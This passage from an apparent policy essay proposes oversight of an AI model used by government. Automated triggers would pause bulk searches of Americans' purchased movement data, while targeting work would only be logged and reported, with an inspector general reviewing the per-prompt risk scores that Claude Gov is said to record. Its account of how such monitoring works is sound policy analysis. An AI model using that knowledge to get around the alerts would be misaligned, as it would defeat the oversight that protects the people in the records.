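Pausing is easier to justify for surveillance than for targeting. A search through purchased records of Americans' movements can nearly always wait a day, so a mistaken pause does little harm, while the people in the records may never learn of the search and cannot object. It would make sense for a trigger to pause bulk searches of domestic data until somebody reviews them, but only to record and report suspicious work on targeting, at least while an operation is under way. Alerts about targeting would arrive too late to prevent a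 first bad strike, but they might prevent another.

An inspector general, rather than someone at the provider, could review the alerts and report violations to Congress. Inspectors general investigate a department from within but have some independence from its leaders. This would partly answer Thayer's objection, because no company could interrupt an operation, and The Intercept's, because someone other than the user and the supplier would see the evidence. Claude Gov already records a risk score for every prompt, and an inspector general with the right clearance could read these scores even though Anthropic cannot.
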